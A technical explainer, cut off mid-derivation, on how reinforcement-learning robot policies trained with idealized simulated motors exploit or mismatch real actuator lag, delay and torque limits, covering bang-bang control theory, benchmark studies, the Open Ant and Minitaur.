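# Idealized motors, control latency and bang-bang exploits in simulated robots

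## Real motors, simulated motors and what a learned policy can gain from the difference

A robot that walks, swims or grasps under learned control runs a *policy*, which is a function (usually a neural network) that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers usually train the policy in a physics simulator, where a fall does no damage and time can run about a thousand times faster than on the real machine. They then copy the trained network to the robot, a step roboticists call sim-to-real transfer.

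The transfer works only as far as the simulated robot resembles the real one, and the two often differ at the joints. Each joint has an *actuator*, which here means the motor, gears, any spring, and the electronics and software that control them. Many simulators replace it with an *ideal actuator*, which instantly produces whatever torque (turning force) the policy commands, however fast the command changes. No real actuator can do this, so a policy trained only with ideal ones may depend on commands that flip faster than a real motor can follow, and the real robot may shake, fall or damage itself.

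### How a policy learns

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. At each time step t the policy receives an observation (joint angles, the tilt of the body) and issues an action, and the simulator returns a reward r_t, a number that scores the step. The learning algorithm tries variations on the current behavior and adjusts the network toward those that scored better. Its target is the expected value of the sum

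Σ γ^t · r_t

where γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A person writes the reward formula. *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) rewarded a four-legged robot called Minitaur for the distance it covered in the desired direction, minus a penalty for energy use. That formula has no term for smooth commands, so if a jerky gait covers more ground in the simulator for the same energy, training will favor it. Training also searches thoroughly. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used about a quarter of a billion simulated state transitions, generated in roughly four hours, to teach a dog-sized quadruped called ANYmal to walk.

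### One command on its way through a real robot

Suppose that a walking robot's foot lands a little early and the knee has to give way.

The knee's **sensor** registers the change, and the electronics pass the reading to the main computer after a delay. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), a study of robots controlled by large networks that take in camera images and language, measured an average delay of 26.4 ms before the robot's physical state reached the host computer. Camera images took about 50 ms. Readings are also noisy, especially for velocity, which ANYmal's software has to compute from successive positions.

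The **computer** then runs the policy, which takes 25 microseconds for ANYmal's small network and 61.6 ms for the much larger model in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*. The policy also runs at a fixed rate. At 50 updates a second, an event that falls just after one update waits almost 20 ms for the next. A simulator normally reproduces that interval but leaves out the computing time. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many simulators advance the physics only after the policy has returned its action, so simulated time stands still while the network computes.

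Next the command crosses a **bus**, the data link between the computer and the joints. A fast bus adds very little delay, about 0.65 ms for the round trip on the two-armed robot of *AthenaZero* (2026). *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) gives a command transmission delay of 18 to 30 ms for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. That is about as long as the policy's update interval.

At the joint, a small **controller** turns the command into a torque. Most learned policies send a target angle, and the joint runs a proportional-derivative (PD) controller:

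τ_cmd = kp · (q* − q) − kd · q̇

Here q* is the target angle, q the measured angle and q̇ the measured joint velocity. The two constants, or gains, are the stiffness kp, which acts like a spring pulling the joint toward the target, and the damping kd, which acts like a brake. ANYmal's stiffness is 50 Nm/rad, so the stiffness term commands 10 Nm when a joint is 0.2 rad from its target. Simulators include this law too, but they often leave out the delay that makes q and q̇ out of date when the law uses them, and the steps that turn τ_cmd into a force on the leg.

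The drive first converts the torque into a current, and a fast inner loop (16,000 cycles a second on AthenaZero) adjusts the motor's voltage until that current flows. This loop has little delay, but the motor's torque is limited. Tan and colleagues found that some controllers made their simulated Minitaur lift its feet but left the real one sinking to the ground, because real torque stops rising in proportion to current when the current is large. Available torque also falls as the motor spins faster. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) lists this limit, called the torque-speed envelope, among the constraints that stop policies from exploiting unphysical simulators.

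The **gearbox** multiplies the motor's torque and adds friction, stiction (the extra force needed to start a stationary joint) and backlash (the free play between gear teeth). It also multiplies the rotor's inertia, which simulators call armature, by the square of the gear ratio. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, used joints geared at 99 to 1, which makes the rotor's inertia at the joint 9,801 times its inertia on its own shaft.

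Some robots have a spring between the gearbox and the joint. Each of ANYmal's 12 drives has one, a design called a series elastic actuator. The motor has to wind up the spring before torque reaches the joint. Hwangbo and colleagues note that the time this takes depends on the size of the movement, so no single delay figure describes it.

The *latency* of the loop is the time from the early footfall until the torque reaches the knee. *Physical AI* (2026) treats it as the sum of the delays at each stage, which is right as long as each stage waits for the one before. Published measurements usually cover only part of the loop, and they vary widely from robot to robot. *Booster Gym* (2025), which describes a training system for a humanoid, reports 9 to 12 ms between sending a command and seeing the joint begin to move. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, Weddington,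 Ölveczky and Baccus (2026) measured more than 50 ms on the Mini Pupper 2, a cheap quadruped.

### What the ideal actuator leaves out

Yamamori and colleagues write the simulated joint as

I · q̈ = kp · (q* − q) − D · q̇ + f

with I the simulated inertia, D the damping and f the outside forces. The PD torque stands directly in the equation of motion, so it acts on the joint in the same instant that the controller asks for it. Their equation for the real joint has the motor current in that place, and it subtracts a friction term that changes with velocity and a disturbance from the motor itself. Even this fuller equation has no delay in it.

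In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) quantified the gap for the single motor of a soft robotic fish. They had trained their policy on a nearly ideal simulated motor and measured the real one only after the fish had swum. The simulated motor had a position gain of 800, while a gain of 5.41 fitted the real one. The real rotor inertia was eleven times the simulated value, and commands took about 14 ms to act on the real motor but acted immediately in simulation. The simulated motor's torque limit was tighter than the real motor's, so "ideal" usually means that torque arrives at once, rather than that strength is unlimited.

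A real motor's torque lags its command because of pure delay, in which the command arrives unchanged but late, and limited *bandwidth*, which means the actuator follows slow commands well and fast ones poorly. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms* (2026) separated the two effects by driving actuators over a range of frequencies. Inertia mainly determined how the response shrank at high frequencies, while the command delay (3 ms in that case) appeared as a phase lag that grew with frequency.

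The simplest model of limited bandwidth is the first-order lag:

T · dτ/dt = u − τ

In a first-order model of a motor, the torque at the joint, τ, moves toward the commanded torque, u, at a rate of (u − τ)/T, where T is a time constant. After a sudden change in the command, the torque covers 63% of the gap in time T and 95% in 3T. If the command is a sine wave of frequency f, the amplitude of the delivered torque is 1/√(1 + (2πfT)²) times that of the command, and the torque lags the command by a phase angle of arctan(2πfT). An ideal actuator is the case T = 0, in which τ always equals u.

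In an invented example, a policy issues 100 commands a second and flips its torque between +10 and −10 Nm at every step, which produces a 50 Hz square wave. The real joint has T = 10 ms, so 2πfT is 3.14. The joint delivers about 30% of the square wave's fundamental, the 50 Hz sine wave that forms its main part, with a delay of about 72 degrees, or 4 ms. The torque at the joint is a rounded ripple that never exceeds 4.6 Nm, whereas an ideal actuator immediately delivers the full 10 Nm in each direction.

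Adding a pure delay of 5 ms, which is modest by the measurements above, shifts a 50 Hz command by another 90 degrees. The torque then trails the command by 162 degrees, so for most of each cycle the joint pushes in the opposite direction to the one the policy commands.

The same joint is almost ideal for slow commands. It reproduces a 2 Hz leg swing at 99% of the commanded amplitude, and lag and delay together shift the phase by about 11 degrees. A policy that moves its joints at that pace would perform almost the same with either kind of motor.

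### Why training finds the fast commands

*Bang-bang control* switches between the largest and smallest allowed commands and uses nothing in between. When the switching becomes a very rapid oscillation around a target, engineers call it *chattering*. Both can work extremely well with an ideal actuator, because the policy can apply full torque against any error within a single step and cancel that torque in the next step, before the joint overshoots. The policy can also produce any average torque it needs by changing how long it spends at each extreme.

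Several groups have seen policies with abruptly changing commands do well in simulation and badly on real hardware. *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) compared four policies for a vehicle, one of which had become a bang-bang controller that did well in the simulator and poorly outside it. The paper concludes that training is likely to produce such a controller unless something in it restrains the actions. *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (2019) describes policies whose quickly changing outputs worked very well in simulation but caused oscillations in the real robot. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) describes using high-frequency signals to gain reward as a general tendency of reinforcement learning.

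*Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020) argues that a policy in simulation exploits a motor modeled as a "pure torque source with unlimited control bandwidth" to make abrupt movements that raise the reward but that no real system can perform. Training for its quadruped, Jueying, added the missing lag by placing a first-order filter with a 5 Hz cut-off between the policy and the simulated joints. The filter's time constant T is about 32 ms, which is still fast enough for a trot at 1.67 Hz.

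The specification is flawed. The designer wants a robot that walks across a real floor, but has specified a reward formula and a simulator that computes the reward from simulated motion. The motor model is therefore as much a part of the specification as the formula. If the model lets torque reverse instantly, the problem as posed allows instant reversals, and a correctly working optimizer will use them wherever they increase the reward.

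Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical form to part of this. They consider training across n simulators with randomly varied settings, a practice known as domain randomization. Write J(θ) for the true expected score of a policy with parameters θ, and Ĵ(θ) for its average score over those n simulators. Then

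E[max Ĵ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

On average, the best score found in training is at least as high as the best score actually achievable. The estimates err in both directions, but taking the maximum favors policies whose scores are overestimated. The difference, called the simulation optimization bias, shrinks as the number of simulators n grows. However, the proof assumes that reality resembles some draw from the randomized settings. If every simulator has an ideal motor, adding more simulators does not correct the motor model.

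The robotic fish policy exploited a similar loophole, though the flaw lay mainly in the simulated water. Maloney and colleagues used a fast fluid model in which thrust depends only on the tail's current speed. Tail speed is proportional to amplitude times frequency, so a stroke with one tenth the amplitude and ten times the frequency gives exactly the same thrust. A policy with direct command of the motor angle settled on the small, fast flutter. Capping the motor's speed did not help, since training then produced a still smaller and faster stroke. The team never ran that policy on the physical fish, so it is unknown whether the flutter would have failed in a pool.

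### Telling exploitation from mismatch

A policy trained with ideal actuators may fail on the real robot for either of two reasons. In *exploitation*, the policy has learned to collect reward that only an unphysical motor could provide. In *mismatch*, it has learned a movement that a real motor can perform, but its feedback is stable only when torque arrives instantly. A mismatched policy gained nothing from the idealization but cannot work without it. Both failures may appear as the same violent shaking on the robot.

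Adding the missing lag, delay or torque limit to the simulator and retraining from scratch can show whether a policy was exploiting the ideal motor or was only mismatched to the real one. If it was exploiting the ideal motor, the best score that training can reach falls by the amount the unphysical property had contributed. If it was only mismatched, the new policy regains the old score, while the old policy oscillates or falls over when run unchanged in the corrected simulator.

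Retraining matters because the old policy will probably do badly in the corrected simulator whether or not it exploited the ideal motor. Suppose, again with invented scores, that it drops from 100 to 40. If the retrained policy reaches 98, the ideal motor contributed almost nothing to the original score, but if it reaches only 70, the ideal motor contributed about 30 points. The training runs need repeating, since a low score can also mean that the learning algorithm got stuck. A policy can also exploit the ideal motor without chattering, for example by catching every stumble a few milliseconds sooner than a real motor could. It will not earn the resulting reward on the robot.

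Few published failures come with all of these runs. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Tran, 2025) comes close, with a pendulum balanced on a motorized cart. One policy was trained on a simplified linear model without friction or rotor inertia, and another on a detailed model of the laboratory rig. Both learned to balance in simulation, so the task was possible with or without friction and inertia. On the rig, the simplified model's policy failed and the detailed model's policy worked, which makes this a case of mismatch. The failing policy had balanced almost as well in the detailed simulation, where the only sign of trouble was a slight overshoot of the cart, so a policy can do well in a corrected simulator and still fail on hardware. Both models also turn voltage into force without delay, and a corrected simulator can only expose a weakness to effects it includes.

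The humanoid in *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023) is probably another case of mismatch. The policy trained with perfect torque tracking did worst on the robot and struggled to swing the leg, an ordinary movement well within a motor's limits. Training with degraded torque was not enough on its own, as the feet still knocked together. The policy became clearly more stable once it also received the measured motor current and could respond to the torque the joint was actually producing.

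A mismatch between simulation and hardware can grow into violent motion even when the reward doesn't encourage it. *Tune to Learn* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the policy reacts to noise or to an effect missing from the simulator, and a stiff joint controller follows that reaction aggressively. This moves the robot further from the states it met in training, so the policy's next reaction is likely to be worse. Latency contributes to the same loop because, as Tan and colleagues point out, instant feedback makes a controller look more stable in simulation than it is on hardware. In the best-known failure in this field, an ANYmal policy trained with ideal motors fell before completing a step. That failure seems consistent with either this loop or motion that the reward encouraged.

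Training with an ideal motor can also be harmless. The robotic fish that swam in the pool had trained with one, and it came within 20 cm of 13 out of 22 fixed targets, and of 7 out of 8 when someone disturbed it on the way. Its policy set the parameters of a wave generator with a frequency limit, rather than commanding the motor directly, and the real tail beat at 1.3 Hz. At that frequency, a 14 ms delay shifts the stroke by less than 7 degrees of phase.

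## Simulated benchmarks: when switching between full forces is the best policy

Trained policies often push their commands to the limits of the allowed range even when every value in between is available. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) investigated why, using optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best commands for a known system. They also restricted several learning algorithms to bang-bang control, which allows only full force in one direction or the other. Most of the simulated robots performed about as well as before, so bang-bang control is a good solution on many standard benchmarks.

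### Why the best command lies at a limit

Let s be the state of a robot (its positions and velocities) and u a command between −1 and +1. Suppose that the state changes according to

ṡ = f(s) + g(s) · u

Here f(s) is the change that happens without any command, for example through gravity or momentum, and g(s) is the effect of one unit of command. The command u appears only to the first power, so doubling the command doubles its effect. A robot with ideal torque motors fits this form because acceleration is proportional to force. The designer wants to maximize the total of r(s) − c(u) over the whole run, where r is the reward for being in a given state and c is the penalty for using a given command.

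Pontryagin's maximum principle is a theorem about the commands that achieve this maximum. It uses a quantity p, the costate, which measures how much the best achievable future reward would rise if the present state were slightly different. From p one builds the Hamiltonian:

H = r(s) − c(u) + p · (f(s) + g(s) · u)

H is the current reward plus the rate at which the robot's motion is improving its prospects for future reward. According to the theorem, an optimal command u maximizes H at every instant. The only part of H that depends on u is σ · u − c(u), where σ = p · g(s). The sign of σ gives the direction in which a push would help, and its size gives how much the push would help.

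If the reward does not penalize commands, the quantity to maximize is σ · u. This is a straight line in u, so it is highest at one end of the allowed interval. The best command is therefore +1 when σ is positive and −1 when σ is negative. A half-strength push is never best, because if it helps, a full-strength push in the same direction helps twice as much.

A penalty equal to the absolute value of u, which resembles fuel consumption, adds a third option. Each unit of push adds 1 to the penalty and gains at most the size of σ. When σ is between −1 and +1, the penalty outweighs the gain, so the best command is zero. Outside that range, the best command is still full force. Control theorists call this bang-off-bang control.

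With a quadratic cost, u², the quantity σ · u − u² peaks at u = σ/2, so the best command is σ/2, cut off at the limits. This command changes gradually whenever σ does, so small corrections get small commands. Of these three costs, only the quadratic one generally produces a smooth controller.

The rule for free commands has a gap at σ = 0. If σ only passes through zero, the command switches at that moment. If σ stays at zero for a while, a stretch known as a singular arc, every command gives the same H and the theorem does not determine which to use. This happens when a mass is already at rest at its target. It needs zero force, which a two-valued controller can only approximate by alternating between +1 and −1. Faster alternation approximates it better, and in continuous time a bang-bang solution may have to switch infinitely often in a finite interval, which is chattering in the strict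 mathematical sense. A simulator with fixed time steps allows at most one switch per step. If the force on a 1 kg mass flips between +1 and −1 newton 100 times a second, the mass moves back and forth by only 0.025 mm. The movement would hardly affect a reward for staying at the target, although the motor reverses its full force at every step.

The theorem applies to smooth systems in continuous time, but a learned policy acts in discrete steps. The discrete-time version requires the set of allowed commands to include every value between any two of its members, and a set of only two values does not meet that condition. Seyde and colleagues judged the steps in their benchmarks short enough for the continuous result to be a good approximation. Walking is also not smooth, because the robot's velocity jumps at footfalls. The derivation therefore gives a reason to expect extreme commands in walking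 but does not prove that they are optimal.

### Moving a mass one meter

A simple example that can be solved by hand shows both the appeal of full force and its sensitivity to timing. A 1 kg mass on a frictionless track must travel 1 m and stop in the shortest possible time, with a force of at most 1 N. The costate that multiplies the force is linear in time, so it crosses zero at most once, and the optimal force therefore switches at most once.

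The solution is to push forward at full force for 1 s and then brake at full force for 1 s. The mass covers 0.5 m while it speeds up to 1 m/s and another 0.5 m while it slows down. No other use of the force completes the move in 2 s.

If the brake takes effect 20 ms late, the mass is moving at 1.02 m/s and has covered 0.5202 m when braking begins. It needs the same distance again to stop, so it comes to rest at 1.0404 m, about 4% too far.

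A feedback controller would push the mass back after the overshoot, but if it always works from a state that is 20 ms old, it will also brake late on the return. The successive overshoots are about 40 mm, 8 mm and 4 mm, and the mass ends up swinging 2.3 mm to either side of the target about 3.7 times a second, with the motor at full force throughout. Without the delay, the same rule would have stopped the mass exactly at the target.

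This is a mismatch rather than exploitation. Full-force switching is still the fastest way to make the move when there is a delay, and a policy trained with the delay can command braking 20 ms sooner. The move then takes 2.02 s, counted from the first command. Latency injection, which deliberately delays signals during training, lets a policy learn such corrections.

### A slower motor still leads to extreme commands

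It would be natural to expect a realistic motor model to take away the reason for bang-bang control. Adding the first-order lag from the previous section, however, only makes the delivered force τ one more part of the state:

ṡ = f(s) + g(s) · τ

τ̇ = −τ/T + u/T

The command u now acts on the force, which acts on the robot, but H is still linear in u. The only term containing u is p_τ · u/T, where p_τ is the costate of the force. With no penalty on commands, this term is largest when u is at one of its limits, so the earlier argument still applies. It also applies to a PD controller, whose torque formula multiplies the target angle by the constant kp, and to a fixed delay, which leaves the system linear in the command.

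For the 1 kg mass, a motor with a time constant T of 20 ms adds a switch to the best command. The fastest way to arrive at rest, with no force left in the motor, is to command full force forward for about 1.000 s, backward for 1.014 s and forward again for 0.014 s. The final pulse cancels the braking force that would otherwise remain after the mass has stopped. The whole move takes 2.028 s, which is 1.4% longer than with the ideal motor, and the best command is less smooth.

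The lag does make fast switching less valuable. If a policy earned its reward by shaking a limb faster than a real motor can, it loses that reward when trained with the lag, while a policy that relied on long pushes at full strength keeps nearly all of it. But without a penalty on commands, training with the lag gives a policy no reason to remove the remaining fast switches, because they barely affect the reward. A designer who wants gentle commands has to reward them separately or restrict what the policy may command.

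### Eight tasks with two commands per joint

Seyde and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a fixed set of simulated tasks for comparing learning algorithms (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020, *dm_control*). Two of the tasks are to swing up a pole hinged to a cart, one is to spin an object with a finger, and the other five are to make a cheetah, a two-legged walker, a quadruped, a dog and a humanoid walk or run. Six of the eight rewards don't penalize commands. The rewards for the ordinary cart-pole swing-up and the humanoid's walk include a quadratic penalty.

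A standard policy for such tasks is Gaussian: for each joint the network gives the center and width of a bell curve, and the algorithm draws a command from it. The team replaced this with a Bernoulli policy, a weighted coin for each joint that can only come up +1 or −1. They made the change in four algorithms that have little in common:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns only from fresh experience and limits the size of each update.
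- Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) reuses stored experience and rewards the policy for staying somewhat random.
- Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO) also reuses stored experience, and it can train a two-valued policy without approximating any gradients.
- DreamerV2 learns a model of the task from images and uses the model's predictions to train its policy.

The two-valued policies learned about as well as the Gaussian ones in most combinations of task and algorithm. The theory explains one of the exceptions, the cart-pole swing-up task that penalizes large commands. There, the two-valued policy swung the pole up and kept it balanced, but it kept incurring the penalty for full force when almost no force was needed. The two-valued version of SAC also did worse on the cart-pole tasks, where it tended to settle on a poor policy too early, and DreamerV2 had trouble with the finger task.

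The Gaussian policies could output any command in the range, but mostly output commands near its limits. When the team sorted 1,000 steps of commands from trained MPO policies into 11 bins per joint, the outermost bins dominated for the finger, the walker and the quadruped. On the cart-pole swing-up, the policy used full force to raise the pole and commands near zero to hold it up, as one would expect with a penalty on commands.

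The quadruped is a useful check on the argument about lag. The Control Suite moves its joints through position actuators with a built-in filter that has a time scale of 100 ms, so they are far from ideal, yet the Gaussian policies still chose extreme commands. However, the histograms ignore the order of commands, so they show how often a policy used full force but not how rapidly it switched.

A two-valued policy could also have done well because large random commands carry a robot into more varied situations early in training, which may make up for a cruder final policy. To separate the effect of exploration from that of the final policy, Seyde and colleagues trained new student policies to imitate a teacher, a Gaussian policy that had already been trained. The student acted in the simulator, and the teacher supplied the command it would have given in each state. For the two-valued student,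 the team converted that command to one of the two extremes. Because the student did not need to explore, its score depended mainly on whether two commands were enough to express the teacher's behavior. Two commands were nearly enough on every task except the humanoid.

### Delay, noise and action penalties

The late brake suggests that bang-bang policies should be fragile, as control engineers also argue. To test this, Seyde and colleagues degraded the sensing of MPO policies trained under clean conditions. In one test, every reading arrived six steps late. The benchmarks run at 40 to 100 commands a second, so six steps is 60 to 150 ms, longer than the delays most groups report for legged robots. Other tests added noise, made readings freeze or drop to zero for five steps at a time, or cut the policy rate to between a tenth and a quarter of normal.

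Under disturbances, the two-valued policies kept about the same share of their undisturbed scores as the Gaussian ones. The two kinds also learned about equally well when the team changed the robots' mass, shape, friction or damping during training.

On its own, this comparison is weaker than it looks because the Gaussian policies had mostly become bang-bang controllers too, so the test largely compared one set of full-force policies with another. To address this, the team ran a second experiment in which they trained Gaussian policies for the walker and the quadruped with a quadratic penalty on commands, a penalty on the change from one command to the next, or both. The commands became smaller and smoother, but the policies were only slightly more robust to the same disturbances.

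These results count against the simple view that delay breaks switching policies but not smooth ones. Seyde and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot's body acts as a low-pass filter. A heavy limb can't follow a force that reverses many times a second, so its position responds to roughly the average of the commands, and a smooth policy would have produced much the same average. This explanation is plausible for heavy limbs under force control, but less so for a light limb or a stiff position controller.

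The study used no hardware, and even its simulated disturbances tested late and faulty information more than weak or sluggish motors, because none of them added a lag or a torque-speed limit to the actuators. Simulated scores also leave out heat and gear wear, which are among the reasons for smoothness penalties on real machines. Seyde and colleagues warn that the bang-bang behavior they found could damage real systems.

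Penalties on commands also lowered the quadruped's score as measured by the original reward. They did more harm where reward was rare. On versions of the cart-pole and walker tasks that gave no reward until the robot was already doing fairly well, Gaussian and three-valued policies with an action penalty never found the reward. They learned to save effort by doing very little, and their returns settled at zero. The two-valued policies solved these tasks. Since +1 and −1 have the same square, such a policy incurs the same penalty at every step whatever it does, so the penalty cannot discourage exploration.

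### Coarse commands since 2021

Later work has mostly treated coarse commands as a way to simplify the learning algorithm. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, used no separate policy network. Their algorithm, Decoupled Q-Networks (DecQN), estimates the value of three commands (full force in either direction, or zero) separately for each joint and picks the best. For a simulated dog with 38 actuators, this takes 114 estimates instead of the more than 10^18 needed to cover every combination of commands. DecQN was competitive with two established algorithms that use continuous commands, both on the dog and on smaller robots.

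The number of levels a robot needs seems to depend on what the command controls. When the same team had DecQN send target angles to a simulated Mini Cheetah, a small quadruped, they gave each joint 31 levels. In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) found that a simulated robot arm that took velocity commands started poorly with two-valued commands and did well only after the algorithm had moved on to finer ones. They point out that acceleration control smooths the commands more than velocity control does. For example, a force that flips between +1 and −1 newton 100 times a second moves the 1 kg mass by 0.025 mm, while a velocity that flips between +1 and −1 m/s at the same rate moves it by 10 mm, 400 times as far.

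*Growing Q-Networks* also aims to keep the exploration but remove the switching. Training begins with two commands per joint and increases the number in stages to nine. With a quadratic penalty in the reward, the finished policies were clearly smoother and scored only slightly lower on the original task. This is a better trade-off than in the 2021 experiments, where the penalty reduced the quadruped's performance somewhat.

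Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026), an independent group, re-ran some of these methods in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*. They compared two-valued MPO and PPO with several algorithms that choose among a few levels, using up to seven training runs per task. Two-valued MPO had the highest average on both walker tasks. On the running task it scored 738, against 713 for their own method, which can use up to nine levels, and 258 for two-valued PPO. They didn't test a Gaussian policy, so the comparison can't show what a continuous range would have added.

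DecQN also did badly in this re-test, scoring 119 on the running task. Nooranbakht and colleagues used the original paper's settings where it gave them, and did not investigate the gap. Results with coarse commands evidently depend a lot on the algorithm and its implementation, so one two-valued policy's success does not guarantee that another will succeed.

The re-test does support the idea that coarse commands help exploration. Two of five runs on the quadruped's walking task ended far below the rest when the team's method had all nine levels from the beginning, but none did when it began with three levels and added the others later. All three papers report only simulated results, and the 2022 paper lists physical systems as future work.

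### The Open Ant: jitter that moved only the simulated robot

The Gymnasium Ant, a simulated four-legged body, is one of the most widely used benchmark robots in algorithm research, and the Control Suite's quadruped is loosely based on the same design. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a physical version about a third of the size, with eight motorized joints and a mass of 1.2 kg, along with a matching simulation. The reward it describes is only progress in the desired direction. It omits the original benchmark's penalty for large commands, and without that penalty the maximum principle points to commands at their limits.

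In early attempts to train in simulation, policies found a bang-bang strategy that rapidly jittered the feet. This moved the simulated ant forward and earned a high reward, but the real ant did not move forward when its legs made the same motions. Lupu and colleagues call these runs unreported and give no scores, settings or number of affected policies. Their description fits exploitation better than mismatch, because the reward came from an effect that the real robot could not reproduce.

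The effect probably involved more than the motors. To test their simulator, Lupu and colleagues sent high-frequency commands to the simulated joints and checked whether the body crept along the ground. They stopped the sliding by changing two settings that control how soft and how damped the contact between foot and floor is, which suggests that the contact model was the main loophole. A more sluggish simulated motor might also have reduced the sliding, because the foot has to shake quickly to produce it.

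The team also slowed the motors down, but for a different reason. With the gains they had chosen, the simulated joints reacted too aggressively to small errors, so they added a time constant of 0.12 s to the motor model. The simulated policies issued a new command every 0.12 s. As in the previous section's example, a lag as long as the policy's time step lets through only about 30% of a flip at every step, so the change also weakens any jitter, but it does not stop a policy from commanding the extremes. The paper does not test the two repairs separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

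Training directly on the robot avoids the problem, because the reward comes from real movement over a real floor. In five separate 80-minute runs, SAC learned to make the physical ant walk without any simulation.

After the repairs, Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation, picked ten whose simulated speeds ranged from 13 to 23 cm/s, and ran each on the physical ant for ten minutes. All ten made it walk in the right direction, but their order changed. The fastest policy in simulation came only sixth on the robot, so the simulated score was still an unreliable guide to which policy to use.

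## Minitaur, 2018: a walking policy meets real latency

When Tan and colleagues trained policies for Minitaur in 2018, the simulation errors that mattered most were in the motors and the timing of the feedback, whereas the Open Ant's first simulator had mainly modeled the contact between foot and floor wrongly. One of the team's first Minitaur policies walked slowly in simulation, but the real robot fell immediately. The team then gave the simulator a more realistic motor model and delayed its sensor readings. Policies trained in the new version trotted and galloped on the real robot without further training.

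Minitaur has eight motors, two per leg, which drive the legs without gearboxes. A small microcontroller reads the sensors and runs the joints' PD controllers, but it is too weak to run a neural network. The team therefore added a second computer, an Nvidia Jetson TX2, connected to the microcontroller by a serial link. Every sensor reading had to cross that link to reach the policy, and every target angle had to cross back. The TX2 did not run a real-time operating system, so the policy rate varied between about 150 and 200 Hz.

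### A simulated motor that cannot overshoot

The team used Bullet, a physics engine that comes with its own position-controlled motor. Its formula looks like that of a PD controller, but Bullet treats it as a constraint, a condition that must hold at the end of each time step:

kp · (q* − q₊) − kd · q̇₊ = 0

Here q₊ and q̇₊ are the joint's angle and velocity at the end of the step, and the target velocity is zero. The physics solver solves the equation for the torque. A real servo must compute its torque using only the angle and velocity it has already measured.

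A short calculation shows how much this matters. Over a step of length Δt, the angle changes by Δt · q̇₊. Substituting this into the constraint gives

q* − q₊ = (q* − q) · kd / (kd + kp · Δt)

The fraction on the right is between 0 and 1 for any positive gains. The error therefore shrinks at every step and never changes sign, so a joint without a torque limit cannot overshoot or oscillate. The joint's inertia does not appear in the equation because the solver supplies whatever torque the inertia requires. Only the ratio of the gains matters, so with 6 ms steps, gains of kp = 50 and kd = 2 reduce the error by 13% per step, as do gains of 500 and 20.

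Those two pairs of gains behave very differently on a real joint. A stiff servo that reacts to an old reading may still be pushing forward after the joint has passed its target. Tan and colleagues warn that motors with large gains can be stable in Bullet but oscillate in reality. Such a simulator gives a designer no reason to avoid gains that are too high for the hardware.

### The replacement motor

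The new model starts from the voltage. The microcontroller sets a motor's voltage by pulse-width modulation (PWM), which switches the battery on and off so quickly that the motor responds to the average. The PD controller determines that average:

V_pwm = V · (kp · (q* − q) − kd · q̇)

V is the battery voltage, and q and q̇ are now the angle and velocity at the current step, as in a real servo. A spinning motor also generates a voltage of its own, the back-EMF, which opposes the supply and grows with speed. The current i and the torque τ follow from the difference:

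i = (V_pwm − K_t · q̇) / R

τ = K_t · i

R is the resistance of the motor's windings, and K_t is a constant from the motor's specification that gives both the torque per ampere and the back-EMF per unit of speed. The equations include a simple torque-speed envelope, because back-EMF rises with speed and leaves less voltage to drive current. The available torque therefore falls as speed rises, reaching zero at V/K_t.

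The last equation still overestimated the torque at high currents, so the team replaced it with a piecewise-linear curve that flattens as the current rises. The simulator calculates the current and looks up the torque on the curve. In a test with a sine-wave target, the simulated motor's movement matched the real motor's.

The motor model is still ideal in that it has no inductance, the property of a winding that makes current take time to build up. Torque therefore follows voltage instantly, and all the delay had to come from a separate part of the simulator.

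### Measuring the delay and adding it to the simulator

Tan and colleagues measured round-trip latency by sending a motor a PWM spike lasting one time step and timing how long the resulting small movement took to appear in the sensor readings. The delay was 3 ms for the PD controller on the microcontroller and typically 15 to 19 ms for the policy on the TX2. The robot therefore had a fast feedback loop inside a slower one, and each needed its own delay in simulation.

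To reproduce these delays, the simulator stored past observations with their times and gave the controller the one from t_latency earlier. That moment usually fell between two stored observations, so the simulator interpolated between them. With 6 ms steps and a 17 ms latency, for example, it would mix one sixth of the observation from 12 ms ago with five sixths of the one from 18 ms ago.

The team also trained policies in simulations that randomized ten quantities at the start of each episode. Latency ranged from 0 to 40 ms and the control step from 3 to 20 ms, and the other eight quantities included mass, friction and battery voltage. The team randomized latency and control step because both could fluctuate on a computer without a real-time operating system.

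### How much delay a joint can tolerate

A hypothetical frictionless joint with an inertia I of 0.1 kg·m² shows how much more stable a controller looks when its feedback is instant. The goal is to find the delay margin, which is the longest feedback delay the joint can have before its oscillations start to grow.

Suppose that the joint is oscillating slightly at a frequency ω, in radians per second. The PD controller reacts with a torque, and that torque moves the joint. The size of this new movement relative to the original one is the loop gain:

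√(kp² + kd² · ω²) / (I · ω²)

At one frequency, the crossover frequency ω_c, the loop gain is exactly 1, so the response is as large as the movement that caused it. Setting the expression to 1 and solving gives

ω_c² = (kd² + √(kd⁴ + 4 · I² · kp²)) / (2 · I²)

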